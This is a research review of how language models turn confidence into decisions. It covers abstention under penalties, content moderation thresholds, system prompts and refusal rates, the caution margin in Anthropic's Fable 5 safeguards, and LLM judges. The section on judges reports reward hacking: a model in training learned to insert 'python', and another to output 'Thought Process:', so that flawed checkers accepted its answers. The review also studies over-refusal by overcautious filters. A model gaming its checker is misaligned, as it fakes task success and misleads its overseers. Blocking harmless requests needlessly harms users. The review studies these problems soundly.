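Wang and colleagues conclude that models "know" they might be wrong but fail to act on it. This describes GPT-5-nano fairly well. It kept answering even though its average confidence was 0.51, far below the lowest threshold for answering, 0.909. On GPQA its calibration error was only 0.09, but almost none of its decisions at high penalties matched the formula.

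Most of the models were poorly calibrated on HLE, where the ten calibration errors ranged from 0.47 to 0.85. GPT-4.1-mini's average confidence of 0.91 and calibration error of 0.84 imply that only about 7% of its answers were right. Discarding its least confident answers did not raise its accuracy, so its confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3 Flash was also badly overconfident, but discarding its least confident answers did raise its accuracy, so its confidence contained some useful information. Qwen3-Next's confidence was a bigger problem than its decisions. About half its decisions matched the formula, and in the others its confidence was typically only about five percentage points from the threshold.

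Applying the formula raised every model's score on HLE, but all ten scores were still below zero. GPT-5-nano came closest to zero because the formula made it abstain from almost every question. Abstaining from every question would have scored higher than any of the models did. The improvement therefore shows that the models should have abstained much more often, but it is weak evidence that their confidence could be used to identify which questions to answer. The HLE results also come from only 128 questions at each penalty.

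The prompt's wording may have discouraged abstention. After stating the scores, it told the model to "provide your best answer", which a model could reasonably take as an instruction to answer. The version that told models to use their confidence also included this phrase.

However, *I-CALM* (2026) also found little response to penalties when it tested GPT-5 mini on questions about people, places and works of varying fame. With 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, the threshold is 0.7, and 42% of the answers the model gave were wrong. Raising the penalty to 100 points raises the threshold to 0.994, but 43% of the answers it gave were still wrong. The model responded more to the reward for abstaining. When abstaining earned 40 points, more than any answer could, the share of wrong answers fell to 29%.

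### How closely decisions follow confidence

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, reach almost the opposite conclusion to Wang and colleagues. They offered models a series of nine contracts, each to write a short Python function. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if its code worked and lost $1 if it failed, so accepting was profitable on average whenever the chance of success was above 0.5. The models could solve half the tasks on average. All of them overestimated their chances, but their decisions closely followed these estimates. The researchers therefore describe the decisions as approximately rational and attribute the poor results to overconfidence.

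The data support this conclusion, but the test was fairly easy to pass. The model stated its estimate and its decision on the same line, with the estimate first. For each level of accumulated profit, the researchers looked for the cut-off that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones, so a model could be consistent at any cut-off. They also calculated how much each model valued different levels of profit, and report that the value always rose with profit, as it should for a rational agent, but their equation guarantees this for any cut-off between 0 and 1.

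The fitted values also imply that the models were risk-averse, requiring more than a 50% chance of success before accepting a contract. The prompt may have caused this by telling them to decline contracts they weren't confident of completing. For some models, this caution partly offset their overconfidence. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose, although its stated chances of success fell much less.

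The stakes were always $1, so the experiment does not contradict RiskEval. A model that accepted whenever its stated probability was above 0.7 would look rational in Barkan and colleagues' experiment but fail Wang and colleagues' test, because it ignored the penalty.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, found a much weaker link between confidence and action. They asked seven models for the probability of future events, then showed them prediction market odds and asked them to bet. A model that gives an event a 70% chance should bet on it if the market implies 50%. Each model bet on the side favoured by its own probability at most 79% of the time, and some, including GPT models, chose the wrong side in most cases. Most of the models had bet correctly in simple cases such as a fair coin toss. Seeing the odds may have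 changed their beliefs, but moving part of the way towards the market's probability should make a bet smaller without reversing it.

Stated confidence may also reflect more than a model's estimate of correctness. In Kumaran's *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), eight models answered questions and rated their confidence before the prompt mentioned abstention. Each model later saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 AUROC.

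Such a gap could arise even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model gave every answer above 70% confidence and withheld the rest, its confidence would predict its decisions perfectly, but some of the answers it gave would still be wrong. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the rating that a second measure, based on token probabilities, could account for. In the four models that answered without reasoning, the remainder predicted whether the model would answer (a median AUROC of 0.64) but not whether the answer was correct (0.49). He concludes that stated confidence partly reflects a readiness to commit to an answer. If so, a formula applied to stated confidence, as in RiskEval, uses a number that already includes some of the model's inclination to answer. The evidence is weaker for the four reasoning models because token probabilities measure their uncertainty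 less well.

These results can be reconciled with RiskEval, in which confidence hardly affected decisions, because AUROC only measures whether a model withholds the answers it is least sure of, whatever threshold it uses. A model that always withheld the least confident tenth of its answers would have a perfect AUROC, although its decisions would never change with the penalty.

Stating a confidence threshold in the prompt can change when a model abstains. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) told four models to answer only if they were more than a given percentage confident, and varied the percentage from 0 to 100. All four abstained more often as the threshold rose, but they did not switch from answering to abstaining at the stated threshold. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold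 below 80%, but it abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46%. The researchers calculated this confidence from token probabilities and calibrated it on other questions, so some of the discrepancy may come from the measurement.

Google's Gemma 3 27B hardly ever abstained until the researchers reworded the prompt. They tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's results therefore show what it can do with a carefully chosen prompt.

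The same researchers also found the direction in Gemma's activations that separated high-confidence answers from low-confidence ones, then pushed the activations along it. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7% with the strongest push towards high confidence. About two-thirds of the effect came from changes in the model's confidence and a quarter from changes in how it turned confidence into a decision. This is better evidence that confidence drives abstention than any correlation between the two, although it comes from a single model.

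### Grading that rewards guesses

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues attribute guessing to the way developers grade models. Many tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and an abstention. The penalty for a wrong answer is then zero, and so is the confidence threshold for answering. A model that is 10% sure of an answer gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. If developers train or select models for high scores on such tests, they favour models that always answer.

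The arithmetic is certain, but it doesn't prove that grading caused the flat abstention rates in RiskEval. To prove that, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models under different grading rules. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the reward for abstaining in each test question. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports a test of this on four frontier models, which abstained more as the reward rose. But at rewards of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

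Models also differ greatly in how often they guess under the same instructions. In an earlier phase of their experiment, Kumaran and colleagues stated no threshold and told the models to abstain if they saw no clearly correct answer. Four models abstained on between 27% and 82% of the questions, and a fifth, Llama 3.1 70B, on only 4%. Less guessing isn't always better, because it can also mean fewer right answers. When GPT-4o could abstain, its wrong answers fell from 36.3% of the questions to 13.4%, but its right answers fell from 63.7% to 30.0%. It gave up about 34 right answers per 100 questions to avoid 23 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if avoiding a wrong answer matters at least about 1.5 times as much as getting a right one.

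### Why abstention looks harder than classification

In the triage study, several reasoning models followed stated cost ratios closely. The contrast with the HLE results is partly due to how each study measured success. The triage researchers compared decisions with the model's own probabilities, so an overconfident model could still do well. HLE scores also depend on whether the model's confidence is accurate, and every model scored below zero even when the formula was applied perfectly. But the difference in measurement can't explain why abstention rates stayed flat, or why so few decisions matched the models' own confidence.

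The way a prompt offers abstention also affects how often models abstain. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, using the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose. At a reward of 0.75, the models abstained from 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. Raising the reward from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models abstain more, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points with the added line and by 5.5 points without it.

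The triage prompt avoided this problem because yes and no are equally natural replies. A poorly worded offer of abstention could therefore explain why models in studies such as RiskEval abstained so rarely, but it cannot explain why Moon's models did not respond to the reward even when they abstained often.

Moon also tested whether the models failed only because they lacked a good estimate of their own accuracy. He showed each model its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04. These models could not apply a threshold even when the prompt gave them the probability. The triage models without reasoning also failed when the prompt stated the threshold, so the difficulty is not specific to abstention.

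Larger models with time to reason may do better, but the studies do not isolate this effect. GPT-5-mini followed cost ratios closely in triage when it used reasoning, but hardly responded to penalties in RiskEval. Model age therefore can't fully explain why the results differ. The two studies used different questions and prompts, and may also have used different reasoning settings.

The task may also be harder because the model must produce an answer, judge it and apply the scoring rule in one reply. The gains from prompt chaining support this idea, though chaining also improved the answers and confidence estimates. The reasoning models in triage also made each decision within one query, but they did not have to answer a hard exam question first.

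Two other explanations remain conjectures. One is that training rewards answering over abstaining, as Kalai and colleagues argue, but there is no similar reason for it to favour a yes over a no in triage. The other is that models estimate facts about the outside world better than the correctness of their own answers. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) offers some indirect support for the second. It found that stated probabilities were fairly good measures of belief in decisions about yes-or-no questions on the outside world, especially for highly capable models. But the bets in Pal and colleagues' experiment also concerned outside events, and they matched the models' stated beliefs poorly.

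A direct test would give the same model two versions of each decision, with the same penalties. In one, the model would decide whether to submit its own answer. In the other, it would decide whether to approve an identical answer that the prompt attributed to someone else. The chance that the answer is right and the correct threshold would be the same in both versions. If the model applied a lower threshold to its own answers, that would be evidence of a bias towards answering, separate from any difficulty in weighing the penalties.

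## Content moderators and safety filters

The same content filter may serve some platforms that consider it worse to block harmless content and others that consider it worse to let harmful content through. Operators rarely say in the filter's instructions how much worse one error is than the other. The trade-off then depends on the model's default behavior, the wording of the prompt or a threshold that a developer has chosen.

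### One filter on two services

Suppose a filter detects graphic violence in text. A children's story service might consider a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm, because a graphic passage can frighten a child and the service has plenty of other stories to show. The makers of a legal research tool might consider a false alarm five times as bad as a miss, because their users expect to read about assaults and could lose a case if the filter hides a court record. The correct threshold is 1/21, or 0.048, for the children's service and 5/6, or 0.833, for the legal tool.

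Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 passages are graphic, and that the filter has two settings that distinguish graphic passages from the rest about equally well (d′ ≈ 2.2). The cautious setting flags 95% of the graphic passages and 30% of the others, so it misses 5 graphic passages and raises 270 false alarms. The permissive setting flags 55% of the graphic passages and 2% of the others, so it misses 45 and raises 18 false alarms. The table gives the total cost of each setting's errors, counting each error of the less costly kind as 1.

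| Service | Cost ratio | Cost at the cautious setting | Cost at the permissive setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's stories | 20:1 | 370 | 918 |
| Legal research | 1:5 | 1,355 | 135 |

The wrong setting would multiply the children's service's costs by 2.5 and the legal tool's by ten.

The ratio can also differ between types of harm on the same platform, since a missed suicide threat is far worse than a missed advertisement. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* describes a plan for ChatGPT to treat users as under 18 when their age is uncertain. Treating an adult as a child inconveniences the adult, while treating a child as an adult could expose the child to graphic sexual content. Advertisers may instead worry about overcautious filters. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) points out that such filters keep their adverts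 away from harmless content and lose them business.

### Default habits of moderation models

Much of the research on moderation counts errors without weighting some as worse than others. In *LLM-Mod* (2024), an early example, GPT-3.5 caught 43% of 144 rule-breaking Reddit posts and passed 92% of 600 acceptable ones. These figures are now only of historical interest. *Beyond Hate* (2026) subtracts the false-positive rate from the false-negative rate, so zero means the rates are equal. The difference adequately describes a model's tendency toward one kind of error, but zero is a poor target for most platforms. If 1% of 10,000 posts are hateful and both rates are 10%, the moderator misses 10 hateful posts and wrongly flags 990 acceptable ones.

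*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared general-purpose models with guards, which are models trained specifically for moderation. The test used about 200 items, roughly half of them harmful, from each of seven existing benchmarks, ranging from offensive dialogue to statements about social groups. The prompt asked the model to choose option A (flag) or option B (do not flag) and did not specify how serious each kind of error was. In the table, d′ and the criterion are rough calculations from the two error rates, under the usual assumption of bell curves of equal width.

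| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.4 | −1.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 2.3 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 9.7% | 19.4% | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.7% | 24.9% | 2.3 | 0.5 |
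| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 1.2 | 0.7 |

GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-32B discriminate about equally well, so they differ almost entirely in threshold. Llama has a low threshold, but with a d′ of 0.4 it would perform badly at any setting. A positive criterion means that a model tends not to flag posts. This could be because it weights false alarms more heavily than misses, or because it gives harmful posts too low a prior probability, since half of these items were harmful.

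These tendencies were fairly stable. Dropping any one benchmark did not change the ranking of models by how readily they flagged posts, and rewording the policy changed the direction of error in only one of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. But when Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag", the direction reversed in four of the six combinations that involved Gemma or OLMo, and in none of the others. OLMo may therefore pass harmful posts partly because it tends to choose option B.

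All four guards flagged a smaller share of harmless items than the six open-weight general models did on average (33%). Without Llama-3.1-8B, the other five general models average 22% across the seven benchmarks. Two of the guards also missed many harmful items, with Llama Guard 3 missing 34.5% and ShieldGemma 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and a lower threshold would not necessarily help it recognise the others.

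Hu applied costs only after collecting the models' decisions, using five shares of harmful content from 1% to 50% and cost ratios of 1:1, 5:1 and 10:1. Of the six open-weight general models, Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest total cost in nine of the 15 combinations, OLMo in five and Gemma in one. OLMo did best when harmful content was rare, but in all five of its combinations, flagging nothing would have had a lower total cost. For example, if 10 of 1,000 posts are harmful and each miss counts as 10 and each false alarm as 1, OLMo's errors would total about 151, compared with 100 for flagging nothing. This doesn't show that real platforms would do better without filters, because the benchmarks include many harmless items that look harmful, and ordinary posts would probably cause fewer false alarms.

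Hu concludes that the choice of model determines the balance between the two errors. This is true if the operator accepts each model's label, but most of the models also provide token probabilities, and an operator could apply a different threshold to those. The probabilities need correcting first, because all six open-weight general models were overconfident. Hu corrected them with temperature scaling, which divides a model's log-odds by a constant. For Llama the constant was 9, which turns a 99% probability of "flag" into 62.5%. The correction moves probabilities closer to 50% but never across it, so the labels stay the same unless the operator also moves the threshold, as a later section explains.

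Operators can also send uncertain posts to people, which is a form of abstention. When Hu set aside the half of the items on which each model was least confident, the average error rate on the rest fell from 26% to 15%. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) varies the cost of a human review from 0.4 to 0.9 times the cost of an error when deciding which items to send. It is one of the few moderation studies to vary a cost, though the cost it varies is not the relative cost of misses and false alarms.

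### System prompts and the willingness to refuse

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions an operator gives a model before any user's request. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested whether these instructions help models tell unsafe requests from safe ones or only make them more likely to refuse. They wrote eight families of prompts, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification. Each family had three levels of clarity, with three wordings per level, making 72 prompts in all.

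Gupta and Tanwisuth tested ten open-weight models on the same 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt. They tested three frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on only 28 to 30 requests, so the individual results for those models are rough. They counted a refusal as a "yes" and calculated d′ and the criterion from the shares of unsafe and safe requests that each model refused.

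The average criterion was 0.55 with prompts that put answering first and 0.30 with prompts that put refusing first, and all 13 models shifted in this direction. Prompt family accounted for 29% of the variation in the criterion that the other factors left unexplained, but only 8% of the equivalent variation in discrimination (d′). The criterion also fell as prompts became clearer, from 0.51 with the vaguest to 0.36 with the most detailed, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. d′ varied much more between models, from 0.98 to 4.08.

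The criterion moved reliably, but not very far. At a d′ of 2.4, lowering it from 0.55 to 0.30 raises the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses from about 74% to 82%, and the share of safe ones from 4% to 7%. Under the bell-curve model, multiplying the cost ratio by k should lower the criterion by ln(k)/d′. The observed drop therefore corresponds to multiplying the ratio by about 1.8, while a change from 1:1 to 10:1 should lower the criterion by 0.96, nearly four times as much. The prompts stated no costs, so no particular shift was correct, but a general instruction to put safety first is unlikely to give an operator a tenfold change in the ratio.

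The most detailed prompts also add instructions for difficult cases. In the family that puts answering first, they tell the model to refuse clearly harmful requests, which the vague versions never mention. The extra refusals may come from these instructions rather than from clarity itself.

Refusing a request is a different task from labelling a post. A moderator only has to choose a label for somebody else's text, while a model that receives a request must decide how to respond, and it can ask a question or offer safer help. Gupta and Tanwisuth count both of these replies as non-refusals, so a model that recognises a dangerous request and gives only safe advice is counted as having missed it. This may be why d′ was slightly lower with the prompts that encouraged clarifying questions. The labels are also uncertain, because a small language model classified the replies and a human rater agreed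 with the final label for only 72 of 105.

### Stricter rules and severity scores

A platform can also become stricter by broadening its definition of harmful content, so that some posts it used to accept count as harmful. Giving more weight to misses, by contrast, moves only the threshold. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies changes in the definition.

The FlexBench benchmark contains 2,000 user prompts and 2,000 prompt-response pairs. Human annotators, working from a language model's suggestions, assigned each item to one of five severity levels: benign, low, moderate, high or extreme. Under the strict rule, everything above benign is unsafe. The moderate rule also allows low-severity items, and the loose rule allows low- and moderate-severity ones.

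A moderator trained only on yes-or-no labels has trouble with such changes because the labels don't record how harmful the content is. An obvious but mild insult and an obvious death threat are both labeled "unsafe", so the model should give both a probability near 1. Suppose it gives the insult 0.98 and an ambiguous threat 0.80. If a platform raises the threshold to 0.9 to tolerate mild insults, it will still block the insult but let the threat through.

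FlexGuard, the researchers' own moderator, instead gives each item a severity score from 0 to 100. To get training scores, Ding and colleagues had a large language model grade items from two existing datasets using a written rubric, with 20 points for each severity level. They then rescaled the scores to match the original labels, with safe items between 0 and 40 and unsafe ones between 40 and 100. For example, a raw score of 70 becomes 28 if the item was labeled safe and 82 if it was labeled unsafe.

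An 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model first learned to imitate the graded examples and their explanations. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for naming the right type of harm and giving a score close to the target. The score part of the reward ranges from 2 for an exact match to −2 for the largest possible error. If the target is 80 and the model gives a score of 60, this part is 2 − 4 × 20/80, or 1.

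The score measures severity, not probability, so the threshold formula does not apply to it directly. A cost ratio of 10:1, for example, does not mean flagging every item scoring above 9. Ding and colleagues choose thresholds in two other ways. One uses the rubric's boundaries of 20 for the strict rule, 40 for the moderate one and 60 for the loose one. The other tries every threshold on 400 labelled items and keeps the one with the highest F1.

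Choosing a threshold by F1, a common summary of a classifier's performance, implicitly sets a cost ratio. F1 is twice the number of true cases flagged, divided by the number of cases flagged plus the number of true cases. Flagging one more case with probability p adds 2p to the top of this fraction on average and 1 to the bottom, so it raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.80, the threshold is a probability of 0.40, or a cost ratio of 1.5:1. The children's service, with its ratio of 20:1, would instead have to choose the threshold that minimises its own total cost on the labelled items. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) starts from a limit on the share of passed items that are harmful, which a later section covers.

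The table shows F1 scores on FlexBench. GPT-5 and ByteDance's Doubao-1.8 received the applicable rule in the prompt. Qwen3Guard is a yes-or-no moderator with a separate threshold for each rule.

| Moderator | Prompts, strict | Prompts, moderate | Prompts, loose | Responses, average of the three rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 | 77.4 |
| Doubao-1.8 | 78.1 | 79.9 | 73.8 | 76.1 |
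| Qwen3Guard | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 | 76.6 |
| FlexGuard, rubric thresholds | 80.6 | 83.6 | 76.6 | 78.7 |
| FlexGuard, thresholds chosen by F1 | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 | 80.3 |

With thresholds chosen by F1, FlexGuard's average was 4.5 points higher than the best competitor's on prompts and 2.9 points higher on responses. Most of this advantage came from training on severity. The same base model averaged 64.3 on prompts when Ding and colleagues trained it on yes-or-no labels, 77.9 when they trained it to imitate the rescaled severity scores, and 81.8 after they added reinforcement learning. On older benchmarks with fixed labels, FlexGuard was slightly behind the best moderator on prompts and slightly ahead on responses, so its advantage is mainly in adapting to different rules.

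Ding and colleagues emphasise that Qwen3Guard's F1 falls by 19% from the strict rule to the loose one, but part of this fall comes from the benchmark. Half of the items are unsafe under the strict rule and only a quarter under the loose one, which lowers F1 even if a moderator is equally good at applying both. A moderator that flags 80% of unsafe items and 15% of safe ones under either rule would have an F1 of 82 under the strict rule and 71 under the loose one. Choosing thresholds by F1 can also produce a useless moderator. Another guard, WildGuard, scored 66.67 on responses under the strict rule and 54.55 under the moderate one, exactly what it would get by flagging everything.

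Comparisons under the same rule avoid the first problem, and most still favour FlexGuard. However, FlexGuard has an advantage because it was trained on graded severity of the kind the benchmark measures, and the yes-or-no moderators were not.

### Anthropic's safety margin

Developers of frontier models also put filters around their own systems. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it had deliberately tuned the safeguards to be cautious and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Separate classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. At launch, flagged requests went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

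The fallback justifies a lower threshold, because an answer from a weaker model is better for the user than a refusal. Suppose a missed harmful request is 100 times as bad as a needless refusal, which gives a threshold of about 1%. If answering with the weaker model makes a false alarm only one-fifth as bad, the threshold falls to about 0.2%.

False alarms disrupt users even less when a filter runs after the model has replied. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which Claude assesses each conversation after responding and gives it a priority for human review. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, it would raise about 13 false alarms for every harmful conversation it found.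 Reviewers might accept this, but users would probably object if each flag interrupted their work.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls blocking probably harmless requests a "safety margin". Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model so that the classifiers would miss fewer harmful requests, though they would also block more harmless ones. By the threshold formula, blocking a request with a one-in-1,000 chance of being harmful is right only if a miss is at least 999 times as bad as a false alarm. Anthropic gives no ratio, but its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) justifies the choice on the grounds that misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

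At launch, Fable's safeguards blocked almost all biology questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even asking "What is protein?" triggered the fallback. The classifier was probably applying a very broad definition of the content it should block, much like FlexBench's strict rule. A low threshold on the probability of harm can hardly explain this result, since the question is almost certainly harmless.

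In August, Anthropic announced an update that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. It had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe the exemptions for harmless uses in more detail, then retrained it. The company says the new classifier draws finer distinctions and still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests. But the definition, the threshold and the discrimination may all have changed at once. The announcement gives no true-positive rates, so outsiders can't tell from it whether more harmful requests now get through.

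Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for a later version, Fable 5.1, because the model was more capable at cyberattacks, which makes a miss more harmful. It also reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. A more accurate classifier could explain how false positives fell despite the wider margin, but so could Anthropic's definition of a false positive as a use the classifier is not intended to block. Anthropic does intend to block harmless requests inside the margin, so these may not be counted, even though blocking them is just as bad for the user.

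## Judges of model answers and screeners of documents

Developers also use language models to check other models' answers, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. The judge reads a question and an answer, sometimes with a reference solution, and accepts or rejects the answer. Developers may use its verdicts to filter training data, calculate a benchmark score or decide whether to show a claim to a reader. Medical researchers give models a similar task in systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question. The model screens papers by title and abstract to select those worth reading in full.

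For a judge, a right answer is the positive case, as in the experiments on abstention. The judge makes a false positive when it accepts a wrong answer and a false negative when it rejects a right one. Studies of judges often report the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. This is the true-negative rate, and it equals one minus the false-positive rate.

### Lenient and strict judges

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge model-written feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Human experts had labelled nearly 6,000 pieces of this feedback, about 7.5% of them as invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. The researchers call this agreeableness bias.

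Only 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so overall accuracy hides how often a judge accepts invalid feedback. A judge that accepted 96% of the valid feedback and rejected 25% of the invalid feedback would be right 91% of the time, while one that accepted everything would be right 92.5% of the time.

Judges of mathematics often show the same tendency. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts grade 1,860 steps from frontier models' solutions to recent Olympiad problems, then tested 29 verifiers on those steps. The weaker verifiers marked nearly every step as correct. The paper reports the mean and harmonic mean of the two rates, from which both can be calculated if the higher is assumed always to be the true-positive rate. *CLUE* (2025) tested GPT-4o on answers that a weaker model, Nemotron-1.5B, and a stronger one, Polaris-4B, gave to a 2025 mathematics competition.

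The table includes rough values of d′ and the criterion, calculated the same way as for the content moderators. Here a negative criterion means the classifier leans towards accepting.

| Judge | Material | Right accepted | Wrong rejected | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge at the limits Jain and colleagues give | Feedback on programs | 96% | 25% | 1.1 | −1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Feedback on programs | 83.8% | 53.5% | 1.1 | −0.4 |
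| GPT-4.1 | Steps in Olympiad solutions | 98% | 14% | 1.0 | −1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Steps in Olympiad solutions | 97% | 44% | 1.8 | −1.1 |
| GPT-5 | Steps in Olympiad solutions | 94% | 79% | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| GPT-4o | Competition answers, weaker model | 60.8% | 58.3% | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | Competition answers, stronger model | 85.1% | 34.4% | 0.6 | −0.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected more invalid feedback than any other judge in the first study, but it also accepted the smallest share of valid feedback. It seems to have been stricter than the others without being much better at telling valid feedback from invalid. On the Olympiad steps, by contrast, GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.1 at telling the two classes apart, with a d′ more than twice as high.

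Jain and colleagues also combined the votes of the 14 judges. A majority vote rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When four votes were enough to reject an item, the judges rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. The number of votes works like a score with an adjustable threshold. But 26% of the invalid items got past every judge, so no voting rule could have caught them.

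GPT-4o was more lenient with the stronger of the two models it judged. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found the same pattern with 15 verifiers on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning problems. As the models that wrote the answers became stronger, the verifiers rejected far fewer of the wrong answers and accepted slightly more of the right ones. The obvious explanation is that strong models make more convincing mistakes. Some leniency would also be reasonable if the judge could tell that an answer came from a better model, because a better model's answers are more often right. GPT-4o's accuracy figures imply that Polaris was right about 76% of the time and Nemotron about 36%.

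Other checkers are too strict, so the usual description of model judges as agreeable is too general. For *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check whether an AI agent had completed its task. Depending on the model, the programs accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid ones. A program that tests for one expected result will reject a solution that reaches the goal in another way. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) had three open-weight models look for errors in mathematical solutions that humans had found to be fully correct. Two of the models reported an error in 18.5% and 23.2% of these solutions, and the third, Ministral-3-14B, in 69.1%.

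Recent models do much better when they can compare an answer with a reference solution. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models judge 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with the correct answer supplied for each. The models averaged 96.5% accuracy, but this figure may be inflated because the true labels came partly from agreement among the same models.

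The balance between the two errors still depended heavily on the prompt. With a minimal prompt, 81.3% of the errors were wrong acceptances, compared with 52.4% with a long prompt that included detailed instructions and examples. At 96.5% accuracy, a judge makes 21 errors in 600 verdicts. Switching from the minimal prompt to the long one would change those errors from about 17 wrong acceptances and 4 wrong rejections to about 11 and 10, and a developer who looked only at accuracy would not notice.

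### What each error costs

Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate answers for a training set, and half of them are wrong. A judge that accepts 96% of the right answers and rejects 25% of the wrong ones keeps 480 right answers and 375 wrong ones, so 44% of the training set is wrong. A stricter judge that accepts only half of the right answers but rejects 96% of the wrong ones keeps 250 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so only 7% is wrong. If the developer can easily generate more candidates, the stricter judge is better.

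Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers recognised right answers less often on hard problems. A strict filter may therefore discard many of the hard problems a model could learn most from.

In reinforcement learning, the judge's verdict is the reward, so the model in training becomes more likely to produce whatever the judge accepts. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses an idealised version of this process in which the judge errs at random. The outcome depends on J, the judge's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. The model improves if J is positive, learns nothing if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. When J is positive, the speed of learning is proportional to it. A judge that accepts 96% of correct answers and 75% of incorrect ones has a J of 0.21, so training would take nearly five times as many steps as with a perfect judge.

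In this idealised model, both errors affect J equally. Experiments suggest that wrong acceptances do more damage, but the difference is modest when errors are random. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an experiment on writing code in which J was 0.3. The trained model scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances, compared with 20.8 when the checker made no errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best reward was 0.896 with 50% wrong rejections and 5% wrong acceptances, and 0.878 with the two rates reversed. The paper warns that such differences don't show that either error is generally preferable.

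Wrong acceptances become much more dangerous when the model can learn to cause them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The model learned to exploit this and ended with a true success rate of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker. In another case, a judge tended to accept answers that began like a chain of reasoning, and 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". A model can't learn to exploit random errors, so a judge's error rate before training is a poor guide to the harm it will do.

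Wrongly rejecting correct answers mainly wastes useful training examples. *TinyV* (2025) found that 38.5% of the answers a rule-based mathematics checker had rejected were right, often because they expressed the result in different words or notation. When GPT-5-mini checked one model's solutions for *RIDE* (2025), 98.4% of the solutions it accepted were right, but it accepted only 79.7% of all the right solutions. *RIDE* argues that these wrong rejections made training less efficient but did not make it fail.

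Some training methods account for the asymmetry. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that when a model checked answers itself, its rejections were nearly always correct, but a notable share of its acceptances were wrong. The method therefore uses rejected answers as examples of what to avoid and treats accepted answers as unlabelled.

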